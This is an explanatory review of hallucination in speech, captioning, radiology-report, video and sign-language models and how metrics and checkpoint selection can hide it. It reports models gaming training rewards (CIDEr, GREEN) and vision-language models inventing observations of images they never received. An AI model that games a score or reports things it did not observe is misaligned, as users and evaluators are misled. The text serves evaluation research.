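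Aparin and colleagues instead changed Whisper's internal vectors while it was running. They found that a linear boundary in the encoder's vectors can separate audio that leads to hallucinations from audio that doesn't, especially in the later layers. Shifting the vectors reduced the hallucination rate on recordings without speech from 86.9% to 27.3% for large-v3 and from 72.6% to 14.1% for a smaller version, but slightly increased WER on speech.

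### How these causes differ from weak video features

Aparin and colleagues' result points to a different cause from the one suspected in sign language translation. Whisper's encoder already captures information the decoder could use to determine when to output no text, but the decoder does not use it properly. A sign language encoder trained on a few dozen hours of video may not capture the necessary information at all.

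The remedy depends on the cause. A translation model trained on mismatched pairs needs cleaner data, and a speech recogniser never trained to produce an empty transcript needs examples of silence. Neither change would much improve a sign language system with weak video features.

The distinction is less clear when the input is unfamiliar. Wang and Sennrich's models translated medical German well, but produced output unrelated to the source for about a third of sentences on other subjects. The sign language systems that repeated one weather forecast for an unfamiliar interpreter failed in a similar way. In both cases, the encoder had learned features that were unreliable for new kinds of input. However, an ordinary translation system usually receives familiar input, while a sign language translator will have to handle new signers and subjects once it is used outside the laboratory.

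## Image captions, X-ray reports and video descriptions that follow expectation

Just as Whisper adds stock phrases to silence, an image captioning model can add an object that usually belongs in a scene but isn't in the image, such as a fork beside a plate of food. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues measured how often this happens and whether overlap scores reveal it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018).

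### Counting objects that are not in the picture

The team introduced CHAIR, the measure that Hamidullah and colleagues later adapted to sign language. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = mentioned objects that are not in the image / all mentioned objects

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one such object / all captions

The program looks for 80 kinds of object and uses a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. It treats an object as present if annotators marked it in the image or mentioned it in a reference caption. The original CHAIR therefore uses information about the picture itself, unlike the sign language version.

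For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". There was no bench, so one of the three objects in the caption is wrong. Its CHAIRᵢ is 1/3, and CHAIRₛ counts the whole caption as a failure. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which contains no such error but scored lower on CIDEr, with 0.54 against 0.87 for the first caption.

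CHAIR does not count wrong colours, actions or positions, and a caption that mentions few objects can easily get a perfect score. CHAIRₛ also depends on caption length. If each mentioned object has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 14% of captions with three objects contain an error, compared with 54% of captions with fifteen. This dependence matters because researchers now apply CHAIR to much longer texts. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, uses it on detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

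### Training on CIDEr

Rohrbach and colleagues compared ordinary training of captioning models with reinforcement learning, in which the same models write their own captions and are rewarded for high CIDEr scores. "Absent objects" below is the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the image.

| | CIDEr, ordinary training | Absent objects | CIDEr, trained on CIDEr | Absent objects |
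|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 17.7% | 93.0 | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 15.4% | 103.9 | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 10.8% | 106.7 | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 8.4% | 117.2 | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 8.3% | 120.6 | 10.4% |

Among models with ordinary training, those with higher CIDEr scores also invent fewer objects, so CIDEr is a good guide to how often a model does this. Training on CIDEr weakens this relationship. It raised every model's CIDEr score, but it also increased the share of captions with absent objects in all three models that use attention. TopDown trained on CIDEr scores 3.5 points higher than TopDown-BB with ordinary training, but 13.6% of its captions contain an absent object, compared with 8.3% for TopDown-BB. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr penalises invented objects too little, so a model can gain more from matching other words than it loses by inventing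 an object.

Another model was trained with a reward for captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. This training reduced the share of captions that mentioned absent objects from 10.7% to 8.2%, but CIDEr also fell, from 100.4 to 79.3. Rohrbach and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which people rated the captions about as good as before.

For single captions, CIDEr correlated only weakly with the absence of invented objects, at between 0.19 and 0.26 in the three models tested. But people judge captions by more than the objects in them. On 500 images, CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.28 with human ratings, and adding CHAIR, which measures invented objects, raised it only to 0.32.

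### Objects that the preceding words predict

To find out where the errors came from, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two further models, an image model that predicted objects from the image alone and a language model that predicted the next word from the caption so far. For the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, but no fork, so the error fits the text better than the picture.

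The team then removed parts of TopDown step by step. Replacing attention with a simple average raised the share of captions with absent objects from 10.8% to 14.2%. Removing the features that preserve the image's layout raised it to 25.7%. The more objects a version invented, the more its errors matched the language model's predictions, as Bayes' rule implies when evidence is weaker.

The FC model's errors also changed during training, agreeing more with the language model at first and more with the image model later. Translation models' errors changed in the same order.

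Invented objects appeared on average at the sixth word of a nine-word caption, when there was already some text to suggest them. "Dining table" was the most common invented object in nearly all the models, often after "sitting" or "top". Errors can also follow expectations that come from the image, since a picture of a kitchen makes a sink likely even before the model has written "kitchen".

### Normal X-ray reports

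Much of a chest X-ray report consists of routine statements that something is normal, so a generic report can match many of the reference's words. For example, a radiologist might write "The heart size is normal. There is a small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air around it. BLEU gives the following scores, ignoring punctuation and capitals:

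| Candidate report | Mentions the effusion | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "The heart size is normal. There is no pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | No | about 62 |
| "Normal heart size. There is a small effusion on the left. No pneumothorax." | Yes | about 27 |

The first report misses the only abnormal finding but scores more than twice as high. *RadSEM* (2026) warns that overlap scores can also stay high when a report confuses left with right.

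*Baselines for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Boag, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compared neural networks with simple methods, including reports chosen at random and text generated from counts of word sequences. The random reports were grammatical and scored higher on the overlap measures BLEU and CIDEr than the text generated from counts, even though that text was clinically more accurate. The more sophisticated models still came first on both overlap and clinical accuracy.

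*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses a clinical measure instead. A large language model extracts the findings from the generated report and the reference, matches them and grades the differences. The main score is the number of clinically significant errors, which include missed findings and abnormalities that the reference does not support. The team compared 10 models for chest X-rays and 13 for computed tomography (CT, three-dimensional scans) with a fixed normal report written without the image. Several X-ray models made fewer significant errors than this template, but most CT models made more.

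A model that detects some disease can still make more errors than the template. Suppose the reference contains R significant abnormalities, and a model reports C of them correctly and adds U unsupported ones. The model makes R − C + U errors. The template makes R errors, because it misses every abnormality but adds none, so the model does worse whenever U is greater than C. This count gives every missed or invented significant abnormality the same weight, whatever its grade. The template never detects disease, so a lower error count doesn't make it safer for a sick patient.

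The measure appears fairly reliable. Radiologists who checked its decisions on 60 studies confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors. But radiologists also disagree with one another. *ReEvalMed* (2025) points to weak agreement among the experts who annotated a widely used X-ray dataset on the number of errors and their significance.

Clinical measures can also fail as training targets. Corbière and colleagues cite a case in which training on GREEN, a score from a language model that counts clinical errors, rewarded reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repetition.

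### Answers about images that nobody provided

A vision-language model asked about the color of a fire engine in a missing picture might correctly guess red from common knowledge. If it answers that it can see a red fire engine outside a station, it has invented an observation. Accuracy without the image measures how well a model guesses the answers. Finding invented observations requires checking whether the model reports that the image is missing.

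In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" without attaching any images. They used GPT-5 to check whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. On average, more than 60% of the time, the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave answers that did neither. When the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, most failed to do so 90 to 100% of the time.

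Asked about a licence plate with no image supplied, Gemini 3 Pro gave the number as "BYR 3342", from Texas. Asked to identify a celestial object, three models described Saturn, Mars and the Moon. A plate number cannot be worked out from common knowledge, so these are invented observations rather than good guesses. The models reported the missing image more often in consumer apps than through the programming interfaces used in the experiment, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment.

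Asadi and colleagues also measured accuracy without images on six benchmarks, two of which use videos. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. The researchers told the models that an image had been provided and, on most of the benchmarks, required them to choose an option, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model invented an observation.

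The 70 to 80% also includes lucky guesses. MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions, has five options per question, so random guessing gets 20% right on average. The last column below subtracts these 20 points from both accuracies before dividing.

| | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
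| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them, which suggests that it used the images most. It scored 37.9 without images and gained 39.9 points from them, which conflicts with the claim by Asadi and colleagues that every model scored more without images than it gained from them. However, the two figures may come from different runs.

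Training a model without the input gives a better estimate of how well a model can do without it, as with Jo and colleagues' noise-trained EEG models. The team trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the large vision-language models they tested, and it outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

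A model can score well even if it gives every question the same answer. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models tested without images each did this in two tasks, scoring 43% on one and 51% on the other. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA's accuracy on 300 yes/no questions fell from 94% to 50% without the image because it always answered "no", never "unknown".

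Other questions are much harder to guess. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40 to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image but only 5 to 9% without it. So if a model keeps a large share of its accuracy on one benchmark without images, that doesn't show that it generally ignores them.

Some researchers remove every benchmark question that any tested model answers correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this with three models and removed 74 to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks. But three models guessing independently among five options would remove 49%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) checked the rule with five models. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, while independent guessing would have flagged 70%. It flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions other than yes/no, where guessing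 rarely succeeds.

### Video questions without the video

A video can contain thousands of frames, so a model may use some of them and still guess what happened. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, usually with 300 questions from each. It used Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy, generally with 32 frames per video, as the reference and tested how close models could get to it with less information. It considered a benchmark broken at the first stage where a model came within five percentage points of the reference.

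| Information available to the models | Benchmarks that broke at this stage |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
| Question and options | 13 |
| Other questions from the benchmark and their answers | 5 |
| One frame, or written captions of the 32 frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or one continuous tenth of the video | 15 |
| No break at any stage | 38 |

On 35 benchmarks, models without any information from the video came close to the reference model, which had the video. On four of the benchmarks that had passed the options-only test, a model given only the question and options beat the reference model. Wording can reveal the answer, for example when the correct option is more specific than the others, and so can common knowledge about the subject.

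A benchmark can also break because the reference model gets little from the video. If chance is 25% and the reference model scores 29%, random guessing comes within five points of it. Song and colleagues found that many benchmarks broke at the options stage when the reference accuracy was close to chance. For these benchmarks, the result doesn't show whether the questions are easy to guess or the videos are too hard.

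The share of questions that could be answered without the video rose from 19% in benchmarks released up to 2024 to 34% in those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest that language models may leave recognisable patterns when they write or edit the questions, which may make the answers easier for another language model to predict.

Some benchmarks are hard to guess without seeing the video. In *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), which uses videos from a wearer's point of view, Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% on 1,017 questions when given only their text, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. However, Song and colleagues used much stronger models for their text-only tests, and such models might find clues that Qwen3-8B missed.

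### What remains when the frames are shuffled

Shuffling a video's frames keeps the objects and places but removes the order of events. On the median benchmark among the 51 that reached this stage with complete results, models kept 96% of their full-video accuracy with shuffled frames, and 78% with only a tenth of the video. The models were still using the video, but *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) explains that a model can answer such questions from individual frames without understanding their order.

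A model can also infer the order of events from common knowledge. Given shuffled frames of raw eggs, a hot pan and an omelette, it can still put the eggs first. A correct answer would not show that the model had tracked the sequence of events in the original video.

The result is very different when the questions depend on details that only the order reveals. *TimeBlind* (2026) uses pairs of videos that differ in what happens over time. The stricter score in the last column gives credit only if the model tells the two videos in a pair apart, so giving the same answer for both earns no credit.

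| Information given to GPT-5 | Single answers correct | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Full video | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| One random frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6% | 3.0% |
| Question only | 47.3% | 1.5% |

GPT-5 clearly used the order of the frames, because shuffling them reduced its accuracy on single answers to about chance. But even with the full video, it failed on more than half of the pairs. The benchmarks in Song and colleagues' audit also varied in how much accuracy depended on frame order. On six of the 15 whose creators claimed to test reasoning about time, accuracy with shuffled frames stayed above 90% of its original level. But on six of the seven that had passed all the earlier stages, shuffling reduced accuracy by at least a quarter.

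Reversing the frames can test expectations more directly. If a video of someone opening a door runs backwards, the correct description is that the person closes it. A model that still outputs "opens" may be following the usual sequence of events or failing to use the frame order. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) describes a test with shuffled, reversed and blank frames. Video models often receive a written timestamp with each frame and also encode its position in the sequence. Either could reveal the original order, so the test changes the timestamps and position codes independently of the images.

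### Free descriptions of video

Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure how much of a model's free-form description the video supports. The options already contain the correct answer, whereas a model describing a video has to choose what to mention and can add details that nobody asked about. A measure like CHAIR could detect mentions of objects that aren't in the video, but checking "she cracks the egg into a bowl" requires a record of actions and their timing.

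The frames may also leave out the action. If a model receives 32 frames from a ten-minute video, they are about 19 seconds apart. One frame may show an egg in someone's hand and the next an omelette. "She cracks the egg" is then a reasonable inference, but "she cracks it on the edge of the pan" is a guess. Even a model that used every frame could include both in the same fluent description.

Song and colleagues' results suggest that missing frames often reduce accuracy. On 18 of 30 benchmarks with videos averaging at least five minutes, the reference model's accuracy rose by at least five points when it received more frames. Adding frames leaves out less of the video, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the new information.

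The same audit provides indirect evidence that written descriptions can preserve much of a video's content. AuroraCap, an image captioning model, described each of the 32 frames without access to the questions. Claude Opus 5 then answered from these captions alone. It came within five points of the reference model, which had the video, on 23 of 78 benchmarks, and did better on nine. Text-only guessing had not been enough on these benchmarks, so the captions must have added useful information. The scores reflect only the details the questions covered, so a caption could contain the right answer and several invented objects without lowering the score.

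### Contrasting the output with and without the image

One way to reduce ungrounded output is to compare the model's word probabilities with and without the true image while it writes. Visual contrastive decoding favours words that the image makes more probable. A common version gives each word w the score

(1 + α) · log p(w | x) − α · log p(w | x′)

where x is the true image with the preceding text, x′ is the same text with a damaged image or none, and α sets the strength of the correction. The formula equals log p(w | x) plus α times the change in log probability that the true image causes. It therefore uses the same kind of comparison as Hamidullah and colleagues' margin, but to choose the words rather than check them afterwards.

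Suppose a caption so far is "a plate of food with broccoli and a", and the image shows a carrot but no fork. The model might assign these probabilities:

| | With the image | Without it | p² / p′, for α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fork" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| "carrot" | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

Ordinary greedy search would choose "fork", but contrastive decoding chooses "carrot". The formula can also favour nonsense. A word with a probability of one in a thousand with the image and one in two million without it would score 2, higher than either "fork" or "carrot". Practical versions therefore first exclude words that are improbable given the true image. The method can also penalise a correct word because the text already made it likely.

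Corbière and colleagues note that researchers have also used contrastive decoding to counter the language prior in X-ray reports. Asadi and colleagues describe a related method that compares complete answers. Their system for heart images runs several models and compares their answers to each question with their answers when the question is rephrased or the images are removed. In a companion study, the method reduced the rate of answers about missing images to zero without lowering diagnostic accuracy.

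That result applies to the combined system. Its individual models still described images they had not received. The comparison also requires several runs for each question. An answer may stay the same because common knowledge predicts it correctly, and a changed answer may still be wrong. Like the margin, contrastive decoding cannot correct a misread input, such as when the encoder mistakes a carrot for a sausage.

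## How checkpoint selection hides the failure, and what would reveal it

Training a captioning model to maximize CIDEr can raise its score while making it mention more objects that are not in the picture. Selecting checkpoints by score can have a similar but weaker effect, because the score is used only to choose which version of the model to keep, not to update its parameters.

### Taking the best of many noisy scores

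Tarrés and colleagues had about 54 checkpoints to choose from in a single training run. Suppose that each checkpoint's validation score is the sum

s = u + f + e

where u is the number of points earned by using the input, f is the number earned by fluent guessing, including stock phrases, and e is luck with the particular validation sentences. If the three vary independently and follow normal distributions, the best of 54 scores is on average about 2.28 standard deviations above the mean. Each part contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance. The standard deviations in this table are invented.

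| | Standard deviation across checkpoints | Expected part of the winner's lead | Remains on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the input | 0.2 | 0.22 | Yes |
| Fluent guessing | 0.3 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Luck | 0.2 | 0.22 | No |

The winning checkpoint leads by 0.94 points, and more than half of that lead comes from better guessing. A separate test set removes the part due to luck because its sentences are different, but the part due to guessing remains because its references contain the same stock phrases. If researchers select a checkpoint by BLEU and then publish its BLEU score on the test set, the published score has the same bias as the selection.

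Real checkpoints are less independent than this. Neighbouring ones resemble each other, so 54 checkpoints are less likely to produce an extreme score than 54 independent draws. Guessing and use of the input also tend to improve together for much of training. The problem is greatest when scores have levelled off and small differences decide which checkpoint is chosen.

Researchers also select among training settings. Tarrés and colleagues report about twenty configurations. With 54 checkpoints each, those would yield more than a thousand candidates, and the best would score about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. Some systems in *Gloss-Free Sign Language Translation* are selected twice, because their second stage of training starts from the best checkpoint of the first.

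### Three invented checkpoints

An input control can show whether a checkpoint uses its input or just guesses well. In the following invented example, each checkpoint translates every validation video, then translates a different video in its place. Both outputs are scored against the original video's reference translation.

| | BLEU, true inputs | BLEU, swapped inputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 8.0 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
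| Checkpoint B | 7.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Checkpoint C | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |

Selecting by BLEU gives A, which scores almost as well with the wrong videos. Selecting by the gap alone gives C, whose BLEU score is much lower than B's. C's gap is only 0.2 larger than B's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A better rule is to require a minimum gap and then take the checkpoint with the highest BLEU score among those that meet it. Any minimum above 0.8 and up to 3.4 gives B.

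The numbers make the problem look larger than it is for How2Sign, where the pose-based model that ignored its input scored only 0.8. A swapped score of 7.2 is more plausible for repetitive texts such as weather forecasts.

A model can have a large gap between its scores with correct and swapped videos without translating the important words from the input. In the artificial corpus with four openings and 64 topics, a model that identifies the opening from the video but guesses the topic has a BLEU score of about 89. With swapped videos, it gets the opening right only a quarter of the time and scores about 22, a gap of 67 points. Applying the same control to a score for content would reveal that the model is guessing the topic.

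### How much is known about different selection criteria

There is little direct evidence from sign language translation. In the comparisons by Dey and colleagues and by Roy and colleagues, the winner by BLEU differed from the winner by reduced BLEU, which ignores common words, but no independent judges compared the two winners' translations.

Machine translation offers clearer evidence, though not about choosing checkpoints. In experiments by Wang and Sennrich and by Raunak and colleagues, a higher BLEU score sometimes came with more hallucinations. These results show that relying on an overlap score can lead to a worse choice, but they don't show how often this happens among checkpoints of one run.

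To compare the selection criteria directly, researchers could save all the checkpoints from several training runs and use each criterion to choose one per run. Qualified judges would then rate the translations without knowing which criterion was used to choose the checkpoint. Several runs are necessary because scores vary between runs with the same training settings. *Gloss-Free Sign Language Translation* reports three runs for each reproduced system, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.63 BLEU points. On Phoenix-2014T, adding the SignCL training method raised the average from 21.97 to 22.35, a gain only slightly larger than the standard deviation of about 0.28 for each method.

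### Why validation loss can have the same fault

Selecting by validation loss avoids the peculiarities of BLEU, but a checkpoint can still lower its loss by getting better at guessing words without using the video. Suppose a model for the artificial corpus assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of the nine predictable words after the first. Raising these probabilities to 0.99 lowers its loss by 1.2 bits per sentence, while using the video to narrow the 64 possible topics to 32 lowers it by only 1 bit. If one checkpoint has made only the first improvement and an otherwise identical one has made only the second, the first has the lower loss even though it has learned less from the video.

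Loss can even favour a model that ignores the video. The overconfident model of the artificial corpus gives 90% probability to one topic for each video. If it is right for a third of the videos, its average loss on the topic word is about 6.2 bits. A model that ignores the video and gives every topic equal probability has a loss of 6 bits, so selecting by loss would keep that model instead.

Swapping the videos leaves the guessing model's loss at 6 bits but raises the overconfident model's from 6.2 to 9.2. The increase shows that the overconfident model depends on the video, but it doesn't measure how much correct information the model has extracted, because an overconfident model has a high loss whenever it is given the wrong video.

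This test takes little compute because it doesn't require beam search. But it supplies the correct preceding words, so it can miss failures that begin when a model continues from its own mistakes.

Jo and colleagues tested EEG models that had been selected by loss, and the models still scored as well on noise as on brain recordings. Perhaps no checkpoint in those runs used the recordings, but even then, the loss didn't show that the selected models weren't using them.

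### Existing scores do separate clear hallucinations

Yazdani and colleagues found that scores fell steadily as hallucinations became more severe, which is evidence against the claim that ordinary scores hide ungrounded output. They write in their abstract that all six scores they name can detect hallucinations, but this test covered five: BLEU, chrF, ROUGE, BLEURT and GEMBA. GEMBA uses a large language model to grade a translation from 0 to 100. They left out the sixth, G-Eval, which uses a five-point scale.

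They used real outputs from four systems for all 642 Phoenix-2014T test sentences, rather than writing artificial hallucinations, and had the language model Llama-3-70B compare each output with its reference. The prompt defined the categories by the number of hallucinated words: none, one or two, at least three but not all, and nearly all.

The next table gives the share of each system's outputs in each category, rounded to whole percentages.

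| Hallucinated words | TwoStream-SLT | SpaMo | SEM-SLT | Signformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 32% | 29% | 14% |
| One or two (small) | 36% | 36% | 35% | 30% |
| At least three (partial) | 15% | 21% | 27% | 29% |
| Nearly all (full) | 4% | 11% | 9% | 28% |

About 70% of the 2,568 outputs contained at least one hallucinated word by this definition, and 13% were full hallucinations. BLEU fell sharply for the severe categories, while chrF and ROUGE fell more smoothly.

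Yazdani and colleagues suspect that BLEURT and GEMBA score subtle, fluent hallucinations too highly. In one example, the reference describes weather that gradually calms down at the weekend, while SpaMo's output describes widespread calm and fairly dry winter weather. GEMBA gave the output 65 points, and a paraphrase that kept the invented details received 85. None of the full hallucinations scored above 50, so the suspicion applies to partial errors.

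In some of these examples, the label may be too strict. One reference warns of night frost in the southern half of the country, and TwoStream-SLT's output predicts severe frost in parts of the south tonight. Llama-3-70B labelled this a partial hallucination, but GEMBA's score of 75 seems reasonable. Yazdani and colleagues had no human judgements, so it is unclear whether the label or the score is wrong.

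Scores from language models also depend on which model does the scoring. For the same Signformer outputs, the average GEMBA score was 38 with GPT-4.1-nano and 75 with Qwen3-8B. Three of the four models tested ranked the systems in the same order, but QwQ-32B placed Signformer slightly above SEM-SLT.

The labels and the scores both come from comparing an output with its reference, so they are not independent. An output with many words unrelated to the reference will usually have a severe label and a low BLEU score. Sentence length may strengthen this relationship, because longer sentences have more chances to contain three hallucinated words and all the scores fell with length. Yazdani and colleagues don't compare the severity categories among sentences of equal length.

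These results are compatible with the masking experiment, in which three systems kept about four fifths of their BLEU score with the signers' hands hidden. If a system guesses a common forecast correctly, the output matches the reference, receives the label "none" and scores well. Comparing the output with the reference can't show whether the system would have produced the same text anyway, but changing the input can. Yazdani and colleagues' test shows that the scores detect many wrong outputs, whether they come from guessing or from misread signs.

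A score can easily separate a group of near-perfect translations from a group of full hallucinations, yet fail to rank two checkpoints that differ in only a few outputs. For example, if near-perfect translations averaged 80 points and full hallucinations 20, replacing 1% of the translations with hallucinations would lower the overall average by only 0.6 points.

### Scoring a translation with questions

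To focus on meaning instead of wording, Ranum and colleagues turned the reference into a multiple-choice test. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, performs each step:

1. It reads the reference and lists the pieces of content, such as people, actions, quantities, times and places.
2. It writes several questions about each piece, with one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones. A sixth option is "not stated".
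3. It tries to answer each question from the reference. The program discards the question if the answer is wrong.
4. It tries again without any text, and the program discards questions that it can still answer.
5. It checks whether the reference supports more than one answer, and the program discards ambiguous questions.
6. It answers the remaining questions from the system's translation alone. The score is the share of correct answers.

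For the reference "in this clip i'm going to show you how to tie a bowline", one question might be what the signer will tie. Only candidate B, "today you will learn to tie a bowline", contains the answer, since candidate A is about making a salad. B would do better on this question even though its BLEU score is about 20 and A's is about 75.

About 5,900 of 10,000 questions for Phoenix-2014T survived the filters, or nine per reference. The results differ from BLEU mainly on this dataset.

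| | BLEU, Phoenix-2014T | Questions, Phoenix-2014T | BLEU, CSL-Daily | Questions, CSL-Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five gloss-free systems | 21.1 to 23.6 | 52.6 to 56.2% | 7.0 to 16.9 | 11.6 to 41.2% |
| SingleStream, trained with glosses | 23.5 | 65.5% | 28.2 | 61.6% |

On Phoenix-2014T, SingleStream is 9.3 percentage points ahead of the best gloss-free system on the questions but 0.1 points behind it on BLEU. On CSL-Daily, BLEU clearly shows the lead, although Ranum and colleagues describe it as invisible to BLEU on both datasets. The two scores also rank all six systems identically there. The questions are therefore most useful on Phoenix-2014T, where the BLEU scores are too close to separate the systems.

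Tests on ordinary text support the claim that the questions measure meaning better than BLEU does. On pairs of sentences with similar words but sometimes different meanings, the question score ranked a true paraphrase above a false one 83% of the time, compared with 61% for BLEU. False paraphrases in English still had an average question score of 55.7%, because changing one or two details leaves many questions answerable. The question score also correlated more strongly with human ratings of paraphrases, at 0.55 compared with 0.28 for BLEU.

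The question score also depends less than BLEU on how closely test sentences resemble the training texts. On the least similar 10% of Phoenix-2014T test sentences, systems kept 57% of their overall question score but only 12% of their overall BLEU score.

### A second test with similar BLEU scores

*SLU-2K* (Testa, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) provides a fixed set of 2,350 questions based on Phoenix-2014T and CSL-Daily. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions and tried to answer them without the reference. If it succeeded, it replaced the wrong options with harder ones and tried again. GPT-5.1 then checked whether it could answer any of the questions without the reference, and DeepSeek-V3.2 checked that the reference was sufficient to answer them. Of the 2,294 questions first written for Phoenix-2014T, 1,373 remained. Twenty people reviewed more than a fifth of the final set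 and rated the questions' quality at least 4.69 out of 5 on average.

| Phoenix-2014T | MMSTL | SpaMo |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 25.73 | 24.32 |
| All questions | 75.2% | 68.5% |
| Numbers | 77.6% | 66.8% |
| Places | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| Times | 84.2% | 79.4% |
| Weather | 75.3% | 70.8% |

MMSTL leads on both measures, by 6.7 points on the questions and 1.4 points on BLEU. If each answer were independent, the 95% margin of error for the 6.7-point difference would be about 3.4 points. Several questions can come from one sentence, so the true margin may differ, but the lead on the questions is probably not due to chance. The BLEU difference is smaller than the margin of more than two points that Ranum and colleagues calculated for single systems on this test set. Testa and colleagues took the BLEU scores from the original papers, so they may not come from exactly the outputs that the questions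 tested.

Accuracy by question category shows errors that an average would hide. On CSL-Daily, MMSTL answered 56.7% of all questions correctly, but only 25.3% of those about numbers. Researchers could use such a breakdown to reject a checkpoint that gets the subject right but the quantities wrong.

Two general-purpose models that could barely translate sign language scored between 5.5 and 7.4%. Testa and colleagues call this chance level, but random guessing among five options would give 20%. The filters may explain the difference, because they removed questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 could answer without the reference, and the same model later answered the remaining questions from the translations. When a translation contained no useful information, DeepSeek-V3.2 may have repeated its earlier wrong guesses. A different answering model could therefore have a higher no-input score.

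### What the questions miss

Neither score measures whether a correct answer came from the video. With noise as input, the systems in Ranum and colleagues' experiment kept 8 to 15% of their question score on Phoenix-2014T, compared with 1 to 5% of their BLEU score. One reason may be that a single guessed word, such as "rain", can answer a question, while BLEU also counts longer sequences. These scores therefore need an input control, as BLEU does.

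The questions also miss additions. If a system translated the bowline sentence as "i'm going to show you how to tie a bowline and make a salad", its output could still contain the correct answer to every question about the reference. A hallucination lowers the score only if it replaces or contradicts something in the reference. To detect additions, one could write questions about the output and try to answer them from the reference.

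A reference can be incomplete or contain information that the signer did not express. This is a particular concern for Phoenix-2014T, where the German text comes from the spoken forecast and the signing is an interpretation of it. A system that translates the signing faithfully can lose points for missing details that the interpreter left out.

The language model that answers the questions is another source of error. Ranum and colleagues had one person answer 50 questions from system translations. The person and the model agreed on 46. On the other four, the person chose "not stated", while the model chose a specific answer. The program counted three of those answers as correct. This suggests the score is slightly too high, though 50 questions are too few for a precise estimate. If one checkpoint produces vaguer translations than another, this inflation could also affect the choice between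 them.

Reusing the questions takes little time. Writing and filtering them took 22 to 24 minutes per dataset on one graphics card, and scoring another system took two to three minutes. For a validation set of similar size, scoring 54 checkpoints would take roughly two to three hours, and scoring only the best five would take 10 to 15 minutes.

The choice of questions adds little random variation. When Ranum and colleagues generated the questions ten times, each system's score had a standard deviation of at most 0.34 percentage points. The choice of test sentences adds more, giving a margin of error of about 2.5 points on Phoenix-2014T. Checkpoints that differ by one point on the questions may therefore be equally good.

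### A procedure for selection and reporting

None of the scores covered here is enough on its own for choosing a checkpoint. Overlap scores are easy to compute but can be raised by stock phrases. Question scores measure content but depend on the reference, and input controls measure use of the input but not quality. The procedure below combines all three. The experiments above support its individual steps, but the full combination is untested.

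1. Before training, remove validation and test sentences that also occur in the training texts, or score them separately. If the system is meant for new signers, keep some signers out of the training data. Decide on the scores, controls and minimum gap at this stage, so that the results cannot influence the rules.

2. Run every checkpoint on the true validation inputs and on the same inputs assigned to the wrong references. Avoid pairs with identical or nearly identical references, because a correct translation of the wrong video would then earn points. Comparing the validation losses first can reduce the number of checkpoints that need a full search.

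3. Discard checkpoints whose gap is too small. The evidence doesn't establish one minimum for all datasets, but a fixed share of the score on true inputs is easier to apply than a fixed number of points. In the invented example, A's gap is 10% of its score, B's is 46% and C's is 95%, so a minimum of 25% would exclude only A. Estimate the margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of validation sentences and recalculating the gap. If no checkpoint passes, the finding is that the run has failed to learn enough from the input, and lowering the minimum afterwards would hide that.

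4. Among the remaining checkpoints, keep those whose overlap scores are too close to the best to distinguish reliably. Score this shortlist with questions or another measure of content, using both true and swapped inputs. This can expose a checkpoint that uses the video to choose a stock phrase but guesses the subject.

5. Have people who understand the input compare the best few checkpoints without knowing their scores. For sign language translation, they need to know the sign language and watch the videos. They can notice unsupported additions and errors in the references that an automatic comparison would miss.

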